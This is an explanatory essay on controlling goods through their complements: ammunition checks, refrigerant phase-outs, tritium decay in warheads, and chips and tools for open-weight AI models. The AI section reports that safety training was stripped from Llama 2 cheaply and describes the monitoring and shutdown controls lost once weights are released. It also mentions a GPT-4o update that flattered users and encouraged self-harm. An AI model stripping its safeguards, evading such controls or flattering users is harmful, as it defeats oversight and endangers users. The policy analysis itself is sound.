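# Controlling ammunition, refrigerants, spare parts and computing power when the existing stock is out of reach

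## What a complement control is and why governments use one

When a government decides that a good is dangerous or unwanted, it can restrict new sales more easily than it can control what people already own. New goods come through a factory, an importer or a shop, which an inspector can visit. Existing goods may sit in millions of homes with no register of who has what, or they may belong to a hostile state. The law may also protect the owners, as the US Constitution protects people who keep guns. If the good is a computer file, anyone with one copy can easily make another, so there is no fixed number of copies to collect.

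A complement control restricts something that goods need in order to work, such as cartridges for a gun, refrigerant for an old air conditioner or spare parts for a fighter jet. A government can use one when the goods themselves are out of reach.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, argued for controlling ammunition in a 1995 statement in the Congressional Record. He estimated that the country had a "two-century supply of guns" but about four years' supply of bullets. He saw no prospect of the some 200 million firearms in the United States going away, because guns keep working with a little care. As a naval officer in the 1940s, he had carried a type of Colt pistol that the military first bought in 1912 and the Navy used until shortly before he spoke.

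He offered both numbers loosely and didn't show how he got either. But the argument depends only on the gap between them, and a fifty-fold gap would still be large if both numbers were somewhat wrong. A more serious weakness is that the four years must be an average over all shooting, much of it presumably at targets and game, so someone who keeps a pistol in a drawer with one box of cartridges may have a supply for life.

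### The terms

*Legacy stock* means the goods already in owners' hands when a control begins. If a city bans the sale of wood stoves from 1 January, the legacy stock is every stove that people in the city own on that day.

A *complement* is anything a good needs to be useful. A desktop printer needs ink, paper, electricity and a computer to send it pages. Complements that get used up, such as ink, are *consumables*. A *durable complement*, such as the player a DVD needs, lasts through many uses.

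Spare parts fall between consumables and durable goods. A fighter jet tyre lasts for a certain number of landings and then needs replacing. So the distinction depends on how many uses each unit gives.

*Attrition* is the shrinking of a stock through wear, loss and retirement. A bar that stops ordering pint glasses will slowly run out, because glasses break, get stolen or are thrown away when they chip. Attrition affects durable complements as well as the goods themselves. How fast either stock runs down depends on how attrition compares with *resupply*, which is all new supply that reaches owners after the control begins, whether legal, recycled, smuggled or home-made.

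### Three different aims

People who propose a complement control can want quite different things from it, and they often leave the aim unstated.

*Disabling* the stock means making the goods stop working. The United States tried to do this in Iran after the 1979 revolution, when it stopped supplying parts for the fighters it had sold to the Shah, hoping to ground them.

*Limiting use* means that the goods still work but are used less, or that certain people cannot use them. Ammunition checks like those California began in 2019 are an example. The seller checks the buyer, which is meant to stop people legally barred from having a gun from buying cartridges while letting everyone else buy them. Such a control depends heavily on its *selectivity*, meaning how well it stops the people it targets without affecting others.

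*Hastening replacement* means that owners give up the old good sooner because keeping it going becomes expensive or inconvenient. For example, under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments cut production of the old refrigerants in steps, and owners could generally keep running their existing equipment until they were ready to replace it.

Whether a control succeeds depends on its aim. If an air conditioner runs for six more years on recycled refrigerant before being scrapped, that is a modest success for a replacement policy but a failure for a disabling one. Cutting a fighter's flights from daily to monthly is a good result if the aim was only to reduce sorties, but a poor one if the aim was to ground it.

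Moynihan's statement shows how easily the aims can be confused. His comparison of two centuries with four years suggests that people would stop firing guns once the ammunition ran out. But the statement was prompted by a new ordinance in Pasadena, California, that would not cause a shortage. It only required buyers of ammunition to show identification and fill in a form with the amount, brand and type. The city wanted to stop sales to juveniles, which were already illegal, and to give police records that might link a bullet to a suspect.

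### What model weights are, and why nobody can take them back

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. Running the model, or *inference*, means turning the user's text into numbers and then multiplying and adding with the weights until a reply comes out. Training, the process that sets the weights, is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs no more than copying any other file of the same size.

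A developer can keep a model's weights on machines it controls and let people send requests to the model over the internet. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but can never undo the publication. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it is describing a limit on its own releases rather than criticising a competitor's.

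*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two of OpenAI's 2025 releases to show what a developer can and cannot reverse. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it hosted. People outside the company then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

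Hugging Face and similar sites can take down an open-weight model, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models have "no undo button". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a takedown is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody else saved or uploaded elsewhere.

What a developer gives up is fairly specific. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, arrive at much the same list. A company that hosts its model can:

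- monitor how people use it, and investigate when something looks like abuse
- set rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send
- cut off a particular user
- update the safeguards for everybody at once
- shut the model down.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy and usually does not know that it is running. Users also bypass the safeguards on closed models, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, but the host then has a chance to notice and respond.

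One protection, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, does travel with the file, but it is cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. That model is now old, and developers have since found sturdier methods. Tse and colleagues rate filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences available. But developers have to do this before training, so it can't protect a model that is already out.

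Tse and colleagues point out that when developers reclassify an open-weight model as unacceptably risky after release, mitigation has to move to the wider ecosystem, mainly the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them. Measures applied through these platforms and companies are complement controls, although the paper does not use the term. People usually assume that the aim of such controls is to disable the existing stock.

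### What a copy still needs

A weights file on a disk does nothing. To get any use out of it, the holder needs:

- Chips with enough memory to hold the weights. The requirement depends on the size of the model. Plenty of people run small models on their own computers, whereas the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power to serve, and considerable technical skill as well.
- A *runtime*, the software that loads the weights and runs the model on a given machine. Developers tend to supply at least the basis of one. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) goes so far as to build it into the definition: an open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process), a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it.
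- Electricity, for as long as the model is running.
- Tools, if the model is to do anything beyond producing text. *Tool access* means an AI agent's ability to use accounts, websites, payments, software and physical suppliers.

How much the tools matter depends on what the holder wants. Toh and Jain propose a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, a system only answers prompts, and someone who wants written instructions from it needs no tools. At the highest, a system can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Most of this requires accounts that another company provides and can close.

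Electricity is the only straightforward consumable on the list, but it is a poor candidate for control because a power company cannot cut off one program without cutting off the rest of the building. Some researchers propose adding a decryption key to the list. The weights would be encrypted so that a chip could run the model only after an authorised decryption step, and whoever held the key could withhold it. Tse and colleagues describe the idea as promising but not yet demonstrated on a frontier model. It could only apply to future releases, because the copies already in circulation run without a key.

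That leaves chips as the obvious thing to restrict, but running a model does not use up a chip the way firing a gun uses up a cartridge. If cartridge sales stopped, every shot would reduce the remaining supply, whereas if chip sales stopped, people could keep running released models day and night on the chips they already had, losing only those that broke.

Chips break, but people disagree about how soon. Most of the interest comes from investors, because a technology company that spreads the cost of its chips over more years reports higher profits. Channels TV (2025) reported a study by Meta that found a failure rate of 9 percent a year, and critics such as the investor Michael Burry put the realistic lifespan at two or three years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reported the opposite view from analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who wrote that Google was still running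 seven- and eight-year-old chips at full capacity. According to Sean Goedecke's personal blog, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The Google and Amazon claims call for some caution, because they are the companies' descriptions of their own equipment and assuming longer chip lives raises their reported profits.

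The dispute matters less for a complement control than for a shareholder. Even if the 9 percent annual failure rate is accurate and nobody repairs or replaces anything, a little over half the chips would still work after seven years. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson warned in the Channels TV report that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. That hurts whoever bought them new, but a working chip can still run the models it ran before, and the next owner gets it cheaply.

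Holders can also get more out of the chips they have. Analysts cited by Ma say newer software makes an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. People can also alter the model, commonly by quantizing it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the file fits on cheaper hardware. This usually lowers quality somewhat. Gun owners can't stretch their ammunition in a similar way, because each shot still takes a whole cartridge.

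## How fast a stock runs down when supply is cut

Suppose a government stops production of something that machines use up. How long the machines keep running depends on how much of it their owners have stored, how fast they use it and how much still reaches them. Call the reserves *I*, yearly use *U* and yearly resupply *R*. Reserves fall by U − R each year, so they last

I / (U − R) years.

Owners who hold 100 tonnes in reserve and use 10 tonnes a year will run out in 10 years if they get no resupply. If they still get 6 tonnes a year, for example because technicians recover refrigerant from scrapped equipment, they draw down only 4 tonnes a year and the reserves last 25 years. If they get 10 tonnes or more a year, the reserves never run out.

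When resupply is close to use, a small error in estimating resupply causes a large error in estimating how long the stock will last. If a stock of 100 tonnes is used at 10 tonnes a year, raising resupply from 6 tonnes a year to 8 doubles the time it lasts from 25 years to 50, and 9 tonnes makes it 100. Misjudging the reserves by a fifth makes the estimated time wrong by a fifth, but missing two tonnes of smuggling a year can make it wrong by decades. Smuggling is also usually harder to estimate than reserves, because it isn't reported.

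When reserves run out, owners can still use whatever they are resupplied with. With 6 tonnes a year of resupply, they use 10 tonnes a year for 25 years and then have to cut back to 6, a 40 percent reduction. That might satisfy a government that wanted to limit use, but it would not disable the stock.

### When the machines are wearing out too

Machines also break and get scrapped. If a share *d* of them disappears each year, use falls by the same share, from U in the first year to U(1 − d) in the second, U(1 − d)² in the third, and so on. With no resupply, the machines will need a total of U/d.

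At d = 0.1 and U = 10, total future need is 100 tonnes, exactly what the owners have in reserve. The reserve lasts as long as the machines do, so the cut-off never forces an owner to stop.

The same comparison can be made in years. Reserves of 100 tonnes would last 10 years at the starting rate of use. If the stock of machines shrinks by a tenth a year, a machine lasts another 10 years on average. With no resupply, the cut-off has an effect only if the machines would outlast the reserves. Moynihan made this kind of comparison when he set two centuries' supply of guns against four years' supply of bullets.

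If the machines are sturdier and only 5% disappear each year (d = 0.05), they will need 200 tonnes in all, so the 100 tonnes run out in the fourteenth year, when about half the machines still work. Even modest resupply greatly reduces the reserves owners need. If a tenth of the machines disappear each year and owners get 6 tonnes a year, need drops below resupply in the sixth year, and owners need only about 11 tonnes of reserves to last until then, compared with 100 tonnes if they had no resupply.

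A constant rate of loss is a simplification, because machines built in the same years often wear out at around the same time. The cut-off may also raise *d* if owners scrap machines early because supplies have become expensive. A government that wants to speed up replacement relies on this effect.

### What owners do when the price rises

In practice, owners don't keep using the same amount per machine until nothing is left, as this section has assumed so far. The price rises and they look for alternatives. Someone who can't get the right ink for a printer may buy another maker's ink, print in draft mode or go to a copy shop. These are all forms of *substitution*, but they affect the control differently. Another maker's ink keeps the printer running, while a copy shop gets the pages printed but leaves the printer idle.

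Economists call the demand for something like ink *derived demand*, because people want it only for what it helps them do. The English economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), asked when a shortage of one such input would send its price very high. He took the case of a plasterers' strike. If houses need plaster, builders will pay the remaining plasterers anything up to the gap between the price of a house and the cost of everything else in it. Marshall gave four conditions for a steep rise:

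- The input is essential, or nearly so, and has no good substitute at a moderate price.
- Buyers of the final product will pay much more for it before they go without.
- The input is a small part of the total cost.
- A small drop in output makes the other inputs considerably cheaper, which leaves more money to spend on the scarce one.

Under these conditions, a government would struggle to reduce use through price alone, such as with a tax. Marshall pointed out that even a 50 percent rise in plasterers' wages would add very little to the cost of a house, so people would build almost as many. If the government limits the quantity instead, purchases have to fall, but the price rises enough to make smuggling and recycling worthwhile. The limit therefore tends to increase resupply, which weakens its effect.

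A legacy stock often meets the fourth condition, because its owners have already paid for it. Someone deciding whether to buy a capsule coffee machine considers the price of both the machine and the capsules. Someone who already owns one compares only the price of a capsule with the price of a coffee elsewhere, and will accept a much larger increase in the capsule price before they stop using the machine.

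Later economists put the rules into algebra. Let *s* be the complement's share of the cost of each use, and *η* the percentage by which use falls when that cost rises by 1 percent. Let *σ* be the percentage by which owners shift their mix of inputs away from the complement when it becomes 1 percent dearer relative to the others. If other prices stay the same, a 1 percent rise in the complement's price cuts purchases of it by

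sη + (1 − s)σ percent.

The first term is the fall in use, and the second is owners switching to something else. If the complement is 5 percent of the cost, η is 1 and σ is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the complement's price cuts purchases of it by about 5 percent but use of the good by only half a percent. Judging the control by sales of the complement would therefore overstate its effect on use about tenfold.

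The formula also shows when Marshall's rule about small costs fails. J. R. Hicks found that a small share makes purchases less responsive to price only when η is larger than σ (Peirson 1988, *The Importance of Being Unimportant*). If owners can switch inputs more easily than they can give up the product, a small share has the opposite effect. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, corrected an error in Hicks's more general formula and found that the rule about substitutes does not always hold either. The safest conclusion for a complement control rests on arithmetic. If a complement is a small part of what each use costs, its price has to rise enormously before use falls much.

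### How much a single harmful act needs

Total use can fall a long way without reducing harm much. If a control cut everyone's ammunition purchases by 90 percent, a target shooter who bought 5,000 cartridges a year would get 500 and have to give up most of the hobby. Someone planning a murder would need perhaps five, and may already have them.

The effect of a shortage depends on the *quantity per harmful act*, meaning how much of the controlled good one such act uses up. If the quantity is large, as for an army that fires thousands of shells a day, a shortage limits the harm directly. If it is small, the control can reduce heavy use without preventing a single use. Higher prices don't help much either, because a person who needs only five cartridges can pay many times the normal price.

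Putting this together with the run-down model gives five conditions for a complement control to succeed:

1. *Dependence.* Owners can't get what they want from the good without the complement, or by switching to another good.
2. *Rate of use.* The use that the government wants to stop takes a lot of the complement, so that a shortage affects it soon.
3. *Size of reserves.* Owners hold much less than their goods will need over their remaining life. Reserves include whatever people buy between the announcement of a control and its start.
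4. *Resupply.* The government can keep new supply well below use, even after the price has gone up.
5. *Selectivity.* The shortage falls on the targeted users, and others can either avoid it or bear it.

A government that wants to disable a stock needs nearly complete success on the first four, but it can tolerate a fair amount of recycling and smuggling if it only wants to hasten replacement. If it wants everyone to stop using the stock, selectivity matters less, and its main concern is how much hardship the shortage causes.

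### The proposal to let tritium decay

Nuclear weapons once looked ideal for this kind of control. Most modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. *Awash in Tritium* (Cochran, Paine and Norris, 1991) explains that as the nuclear chain reaction begins, it heats a few grams of tritium and deuterium, another form of hydrogen, until they fuse. The fusion releases a burst of neutrons, which speeds up the chain reaction and gives a much bigger explosion from the same amount of plutonium or uranium.

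Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so roughly 5.5 percent of it turns into helium each year. In American warheads it sits in a small steel bottle outside the core, and technicians replace the bottle every few years. Without fresh tritium, the explosion eventually shrinks. According to a 2020 commentary published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the yield of Britain's Trident warhead would drop from about 100 kilotons to 0.3 if the tritium were gone from its first stage.

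Tritium differs from the machines in the model because it decays whether or not anybody uses it. A government can't stockpile it for decades as a gun owner can stockpile cartridges. If every warhead needs a fixed amount of tritium and production stops, the number of warheads a country can keep at full strength falls by 5.5 percent a year once any surplus is gone.

By 1988 the United States had unintentionally stopped making tritium. All three reactors that produced it at Savannah River in South Carolina were out of action, one after an unexplained power surge. Some saw the shutdown as a threat to the American deterrent and others as an opening for arms control, according to *The Tritium Factor*, an account of a workshop on the arms control idea co-sponsored by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

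J. Carson Mark, a former director of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was in the second camp. In 1988 he and his co-authors proposed in *Science* that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop producing tritium and cut their arsenals as it decayed. *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith 1989), in the *Washington Post*, reported his argument that this would give arms negotiators a "built-in deadline". The Nuclear Control Institute in Washington estimated that the two countries would have to retire up to half of their 25,000 warheads. That total presumably covered only long-range weapons, since the United States alone had more than 23,000 warheads of all kinds.

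The objections that Smith collected largely match the conditions above. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory said designers could reduce dependence on tritium by making weapons with little or none of it. They also said a country could secretly resupply itself by making a militarily useful amount in civilian power reactors or ships' reactors. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group where Cochran and colleagues worked, supported a ban on making plutonium but opposed the one on tritium because it might not affect the two sides equally. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council staff called it "a technical solution to a political problem", since the forced cuts might not benefit national security.

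Inspectors could perhaps have dealt with secret production. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, designed an international control system to cover every route that could yield more than one gram of tritium a year. The threshold has to be that low because the average boosted warhead contains only about 4 grams, by Cochran and colleagues' estimate. Unequal effects are harder to fix. The SIPRI commentary that revived the proposal argues that decay would reduce every country's stockpile on an identical basis. That is true of the tritium, but a country with a large surplus would be unaffected for years, and the commentary concedes that India and Pakistan may have weapons that use no tritium.

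Even a complete cut-off of tritium would have been slow to prevent the worst harm, because a single warhead can destroy a city. A quarter of the tritium in the American arsenal of 1988 would remain after two half-lives, or about 25 years, which is enough for more than 5,000 warheads.

### What happened when the tritium stopped coming

The two countries never agreed to a tritium cut-off. But the Savannah River reactors never resumed supplying tritium for weapons, so the United States had no new supply for about fifteen years.

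At first, some officials expected a tritium shortage soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*, from February 1989, reported earlier warnings that a shortage could begin that summer and force the government to take tritium from some warheads to keep others working. The official in the headline thought supplies would last at least until the end of the year.

The tritium supply could last longer than those warnings suggested. In October 1988 Cochran told the Los Angeles Times how it could be stretched (*Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*). Technicians replaced each bottle every four or five years, by which time 20 to 25 percent of the tritium had decayed, apparently without harming the weapon. If they put back only half of what had decayed, the warhead should still work for at least two more years. Cochran estimated that a nine-month reserve could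 last 18 months or longer this way. This only delays the shortage, because the tritium keeps decaying and the next refill comes due sooner.

Retiring warheads made a much bigger difference. The size of the tritium inventory was secret, so Cochran and colleagues estimated it from how much production the government said it needed. To keep an arsenal at a constant size, yearly production has to equal yearly decay. The Energy Department had planned a backup reactor that could sustain the 1988 arsenal, and Cochran and colleagues calculated that it could make about 5.35 kilograms a year. Dividing by 0.055, the fraction of tritium that decays each year, gives an inventory of about 97 kilograms for 23,000 warheads.

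They then projected how long the tritium would last with no new production. If the arsenal fell to about 12,000 warheads by 2000, tritium from retired weapons would supply the remaining warheads until that year. If it fell to 4,000 by 2010, new production could wait until 2014. The estimates rest on a chain of assumptions, though the researchers checked them against two statements by senior officials about when supplies would run short.

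Those officials wanted to restart a reactor in 1991, and part of the disagreement was over what counted as a shortage. The department wanted to keep a five-year reserve beyond what the warheads needed, and by that standard the surplus would be gone in 1995. Cochran and colleagues accused the department of adding the five-year rule in 1990 to justify new reactors.

The arsenal shrank even faster than they had assumed. The warhead counts below come from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The last column gives the share of the 1988 tritium that would remain if decay were the only loss.

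| Year | Warheads | Share of 1988 warheads | Share of 1988 tritium left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 23,205 | 100% | 100% |
| 1992 | 13,708 | 59% | 80% |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 46% | 51% |
| 2003 | 10,027 | 43% | 43% |
| 2009 | 5,113 | 22% | 31% |
| 2023 | 3,748 | 16% | 14% |

Tritium decay did not set the pace of the warhead cuts as Mark had hoped, although the figures for 1988 and 2003 alone could give that impression. Between 1991 and 1992 the number of warheads fell by 28 percent, about five times as fast as tritium decays, and then it declined very slowly for a decade. The cuts followed the end of the Cold War and the arms treaties that came with it. By 1993 the government was planning to reduce the stockpile by about 75 percent from its 1988 level, according to GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors.

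Cuts to the arsenal then prevented the shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program* reports that the government made up for decay by recycling tritium from dismantled weapons. It estimated that new production would be needed in 2005 if the arsenal stayed at the level set by the first START treaty with Moscow, and in 2011 under the deeper cuts of the second. In the run-down model with a shrinking stock, the cut-off causes no shortage as long as warheads are retired at least as fast as tritium decays.

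When the government needed a new supply of tritium, it began using Watts Bar, a commercial nuclear power station, in 2004, which cost less than the alternatives, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Tritium Deficit* describes tritium seeping out of the rods into the reactor's cooling system at levels close to the safety limit. It also reports that the auditors feared even the reserves might be too small if production didn't pick up.

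## Checking people who buy ammunition

The Gun Control Act of 1968 required American dealers to record the name, age and address of everyone who bought ammunition from them, and it barred them from mailing cartridges to customers in other states. The record-keeping requirement lasted until 1986. Nobody checked buyers' names against a list of convicted felons before the sale, so the records could only help police afterwards, if an officer went through them.

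Congress took most rifle and shotgun cartridges out of the rule in 1969 and .22 rimfire cartridges in 1982. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 dropped nearly everything else except armour-piercing ammunition and let sellers ship to people's homes again. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which enforced the law, had told Congress that the records had no substantial value to police. Federal law still makes it a crime for felons and certain others to have ammunition, but most states don't require sellers to check whether a customer is one of them.

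A paper log that police rarely read is a weak test of whether checking ammunition buyers works. California built a stronger system, in which a computer check can stop the sale.

### How the checks work in California and New York

California voters approved the system in 2016 as Proposition 63. Since January 2018, residents have had to buy ammunition face to face through a licensed vendor. Since 1 July 2019, the state's justice department has also had to approve each sale before the buyer takes the ammunition. The most detailed account of the procedure is in *Rhode v. Bonta* (Ikuta and Bybee, 2025), a federal appeals court's majority opinion and dissent in a lawsuit challenging the system.

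The buyer shows a driving licence or other government ID, and the vendor sends the details to the department. There are four ways to get approval:

| Route | Cost | What the state checks | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard check | $1 | Whether the buyer matches a gun record and is absent from the list of armed people who have lost the right to guns | 18 hours |
| Basic check | $19 | Four databases: criminal history, mental health prohibitions, restraining orders and wanted persons | One purchase within 30 days |
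| Certificate of eligibility | $22 a year, plus $1 per purchase | Fingerprints and a criminal background check | 18 hours after each verification |
| Purchase together with a gun | $31.19, the fee for the gun check | The gun buyer's background check | That purchase only, after a 10-day wait |

Nearly everyone uses the standard check. It is quick because the department only has to find the buyer in the Automated Firearms System, its file of gun records, and look at one list. The basic check is for people with no matching gun record and takes five to six days on average. If the buyer's name appears in any of the four databases, an analyst reviews the entry by hand to confirm it is about the buyer.

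The basic check sets no limit on quantity. Someone who passes can buy one box or a carload.

Californians can still order ammunition online, but the seller has to send it to a licensed vendor in the state, where the buyer goes through the check. The same applies to ammunition that a resident buys in Nevada or Arizona. There are exceptions for police officers, listed collectors and people who got the ammunition from a spouse or another close relative. The vendor may charge up to $5 for handling if the buyer collects at once, and can set its own storage fee if not. It may also refuse the order.

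A 2013 New York law called for checks on ammunition buyers, but the state had no working database for them and suspended the plan. The state passed another law in 2022, and the checks began in September 2023. The seller contacts the State Police, who run the check, and the buyer pays $2.50.

### Who gets turned away

The best official figures for California cover January to June 2023, and Bybee quotes them in the dissent. The department ran 538,359 standard checks in those six months, about 99.2 percent of all its ammunition checks:

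| Result | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480,131 | 89% |
| Rejected because the buyer's details matched no gun record | 58,087 | 11% |
| Denied because the buyer was on the prohibited list | 141 | 0.03% |

For every person the system denied as prohibited, it rejected about 410 for a mismatch. Many of those 58,087 rejections must have been of people legally allowed to buy. A gun owner can fail to match by moving without updating the record, or by owning only a rifle bought before 2014, when the state began keeping records of rifle and shotgun sales. Out-of-date records could also cause identity checks at cloud computing companies to reject legitimate customers.

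But the department doesn't say how many of the rejected buyers were eligible, and the count of 141 can miss prohibited buyers. The prohibited list includes only people who had a gun on record and later lost the right to it. A felon who never bought a gun legally has no gun record to match, so the standard check would reject that person for a mismatch and the department wouldn't count them as prohibited. The 58,087 therefore include both people the law was meant to stop and people it was meant to leave alone, in unknown proportions.

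A rejected buyer can pay $19 for the basic check instead, but few seem to have done so. If standard checks were 99.2 percent of the total, all the other kinds together came to about 4,300, or one for every thirteen rejections. Some rejected buyers presumably corrected their records and tried again, while others may have given up or bought elsewhere. Some of the rejections may also be the same person failing repeatedly.

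More than 99 percent of all checks finished in under a minute. But the average standard check took 170.7 seconds, so the slowest one percent must have averaged around three hours or longer.

Later figures are of similar size. According to The Guardian, California's justice department reported that in 2024 the checks stopped nearly 200 people who were on the list of gun owners who had lost the right to have guns. These figures could understate the effect of the checks because they leave out people who didn't try to buy ammunition because they knew they would fail. They could also overstate it, since people who are refused may get cartridges another way.

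### The lawsuit over California's checks

Kim Rhode, an Olympic medalist in shooting, sued the state in 2018 along with other gun owners, three out-of-state ammunition sellers and the California Rifle & Pistol Association. District judge Roger Benitez ruled for them in 2020. In 2022 the Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. If the text of the Second Amendment covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the case back to Benitez to apply the new test.

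Benitez ruled against the state again on 30 January 2024, according to *Ninth Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NRA-Supported Challenge* (2025), a notice from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which backs the lawsuit. Within days, appeals judges voted 2–1 to let the checks continue while California appealed, JURIST reported in *US appeals court overrules decision blocking California ammunition background check law* (2024).

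On 24 July 2025, a three-judge appeals panel sided with Rhode, again by 2–1. The judges did not split along party lines. The ABA Journal noted that President George W. Bush had appointed both Sandra Ikuta, who wrote the majority opinion, and Jay Bybee, who dissented.

A gun does not work without cartridges. The Supreme Court had already said that people have a right to keep guns in working order, so Ikuta reasoned that they must also have a right to get ammunition. California didn't dispute that the Constitution gives ammunition some protection. This is a problem for Moynihan's plan, because the constitutional right that helps put guns out of reach also covers ammunition.

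That still allows rules that burden the right only slightly. The Ninth Circuit had earlier upheld a zoning rule that kept out one new gun shop, since buyers could go to another shop nearby. It had also struck down a limit of one gun purchase a month. Ikuta thought the ammunition checks were closer to the monthly limit. They applied to every purchase by every resident, including purchases in other states. The state had no deadline for answering, and approval could lapse after 18 hours. The $1 check cost more than $1 in practice, because it was open only to people who had already paid the $31.19 fee on a gun.

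So California had to produce historical precedents. It offered four kinds:

- laws from the Revolutionary War that disarmed people who were disloyal or would not swear allegiance, along with loyalty oaths from after the Civil War
- nineteenth-century town rules that required permission to carry a concealed weapon
- surety laws, under which a magistrate could make someone who seemed likely to commit violence post a bond
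- licensing and record-keeping rules for sellers of gunpowder and firearms.

Ikuta rejected all four. A person took an oath or got a permit only once, and surety laws applied only to people whom a magistrate had found reason to fear. None of them made ordinary people prove their eligibility every time they bought ammunition.

Bybee answered that a check costing a dollar and taking a minute could not seriously interfere with owning a gun. By the majority's reasoning, he wrote, a state would need a founding-era precedent even to ask a gun buyer for proof of age, because that rule also applies to every sale. He noted that the majority did not object to licences to carry a gun in public, though the application costs $216 in Los Angeles County and can take up to 75 days in Arizona. Because Rhode had challenged the whole law rather than its effect on particular people, he thought the law should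 stand as long as it was valid in at least some cases.

Bybee is persuasive on cost, at least for the nine in ten buyers whose records match. The deeper disagreement is over frequency, because Ikuta objected to repeating the check at each ammunition purchase. The repetition matters because ammunition gets used up. Someone who buys a gun may never need another, so a check at that sale can miss a conviction ten years later. Someone who shoots regularly has to keep buying cartridges, and each purchase gives the state another chance to catch a change in eligibility.

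In December 2025, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before a larger group of judges. The chief judge's order in *Rhode v. Bonta* (Murguia, 2025) also vacated the panel's opinion, so Ikuta's ruling no longer has legal force.

Eleven judges heard the argument on 25 March 2026. They were divided over a footnote in *Bruen*, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026). The footnote says that states may generally require a gun licence if they issue it to anyone who meets objective conditions, unless they abuse the process with long waits or high fees. If ammunition checks count as licensing of that kind, Rhode has to show abuse; otherwise, California has to find a historical precedent for them. Josh C noted in *9th Circuit Panel Hears Arguments on California Ammo Background Checks* that the checks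 stayed in force during the appeal.

No decision in *Rhode* had been reported by early December 2026, but the same court has ruled on the footnote in another case. On 22 September, in *Yukutake v. Lopez*, an en banc panel upheld two Hawaii rules that give people 30 days to use a permit to buy a handgun and require them to bring the gun in for inspection. *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the majority treated both rules as parts of a licensing system and required the challengers to prove abuse. Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, thinks this is the reverse of what *Bruen* requires. Either way, the ruling looks like good news for California, although the judges in *Rhode* could still decide that a check on every box of cartridges is different from a permit to buy a gun.

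### Do the checks reduce shootings?

*The Criminal Purchase of Firearm Ammunition* (Tita, Braga, Ridgeway and Pierce, 2006) examines whether people with criminal records buy ammunition in shops. Los Angeles already required shops to log ammunition buyers, and the researchers ran criminal background checks on the people who had bought ammunition in the city in April and May 2004. They found that 2.6 percent of the buyers were legally barred from having it. The barred buyers bought 10,050 cartridges in those two months.

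This suggests that a check could catch some buyers. These people bought under their own names in shops that kept records, so they apparently didn't expect anyone to check the records. The study can't show what they would have done if the shop had refused them, or how many others had a friend buy for them.

The 2.6 percent is also far higher than California's 0.03 percent denial rate. At 2.6 percent, barred buyers would have accounted for about 14,000 of the standard checks in early 2023, but only 141 were denied. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one counts people in one city and the other counts checks across a state. The gap could mean that the checks succeeded in making most barred buyers stop trying, or that those buyers now get around the checks by buying through someone else. Some barred buyers are probably also among the mismatches. Nobody has worked out how much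 each explanation contributes.

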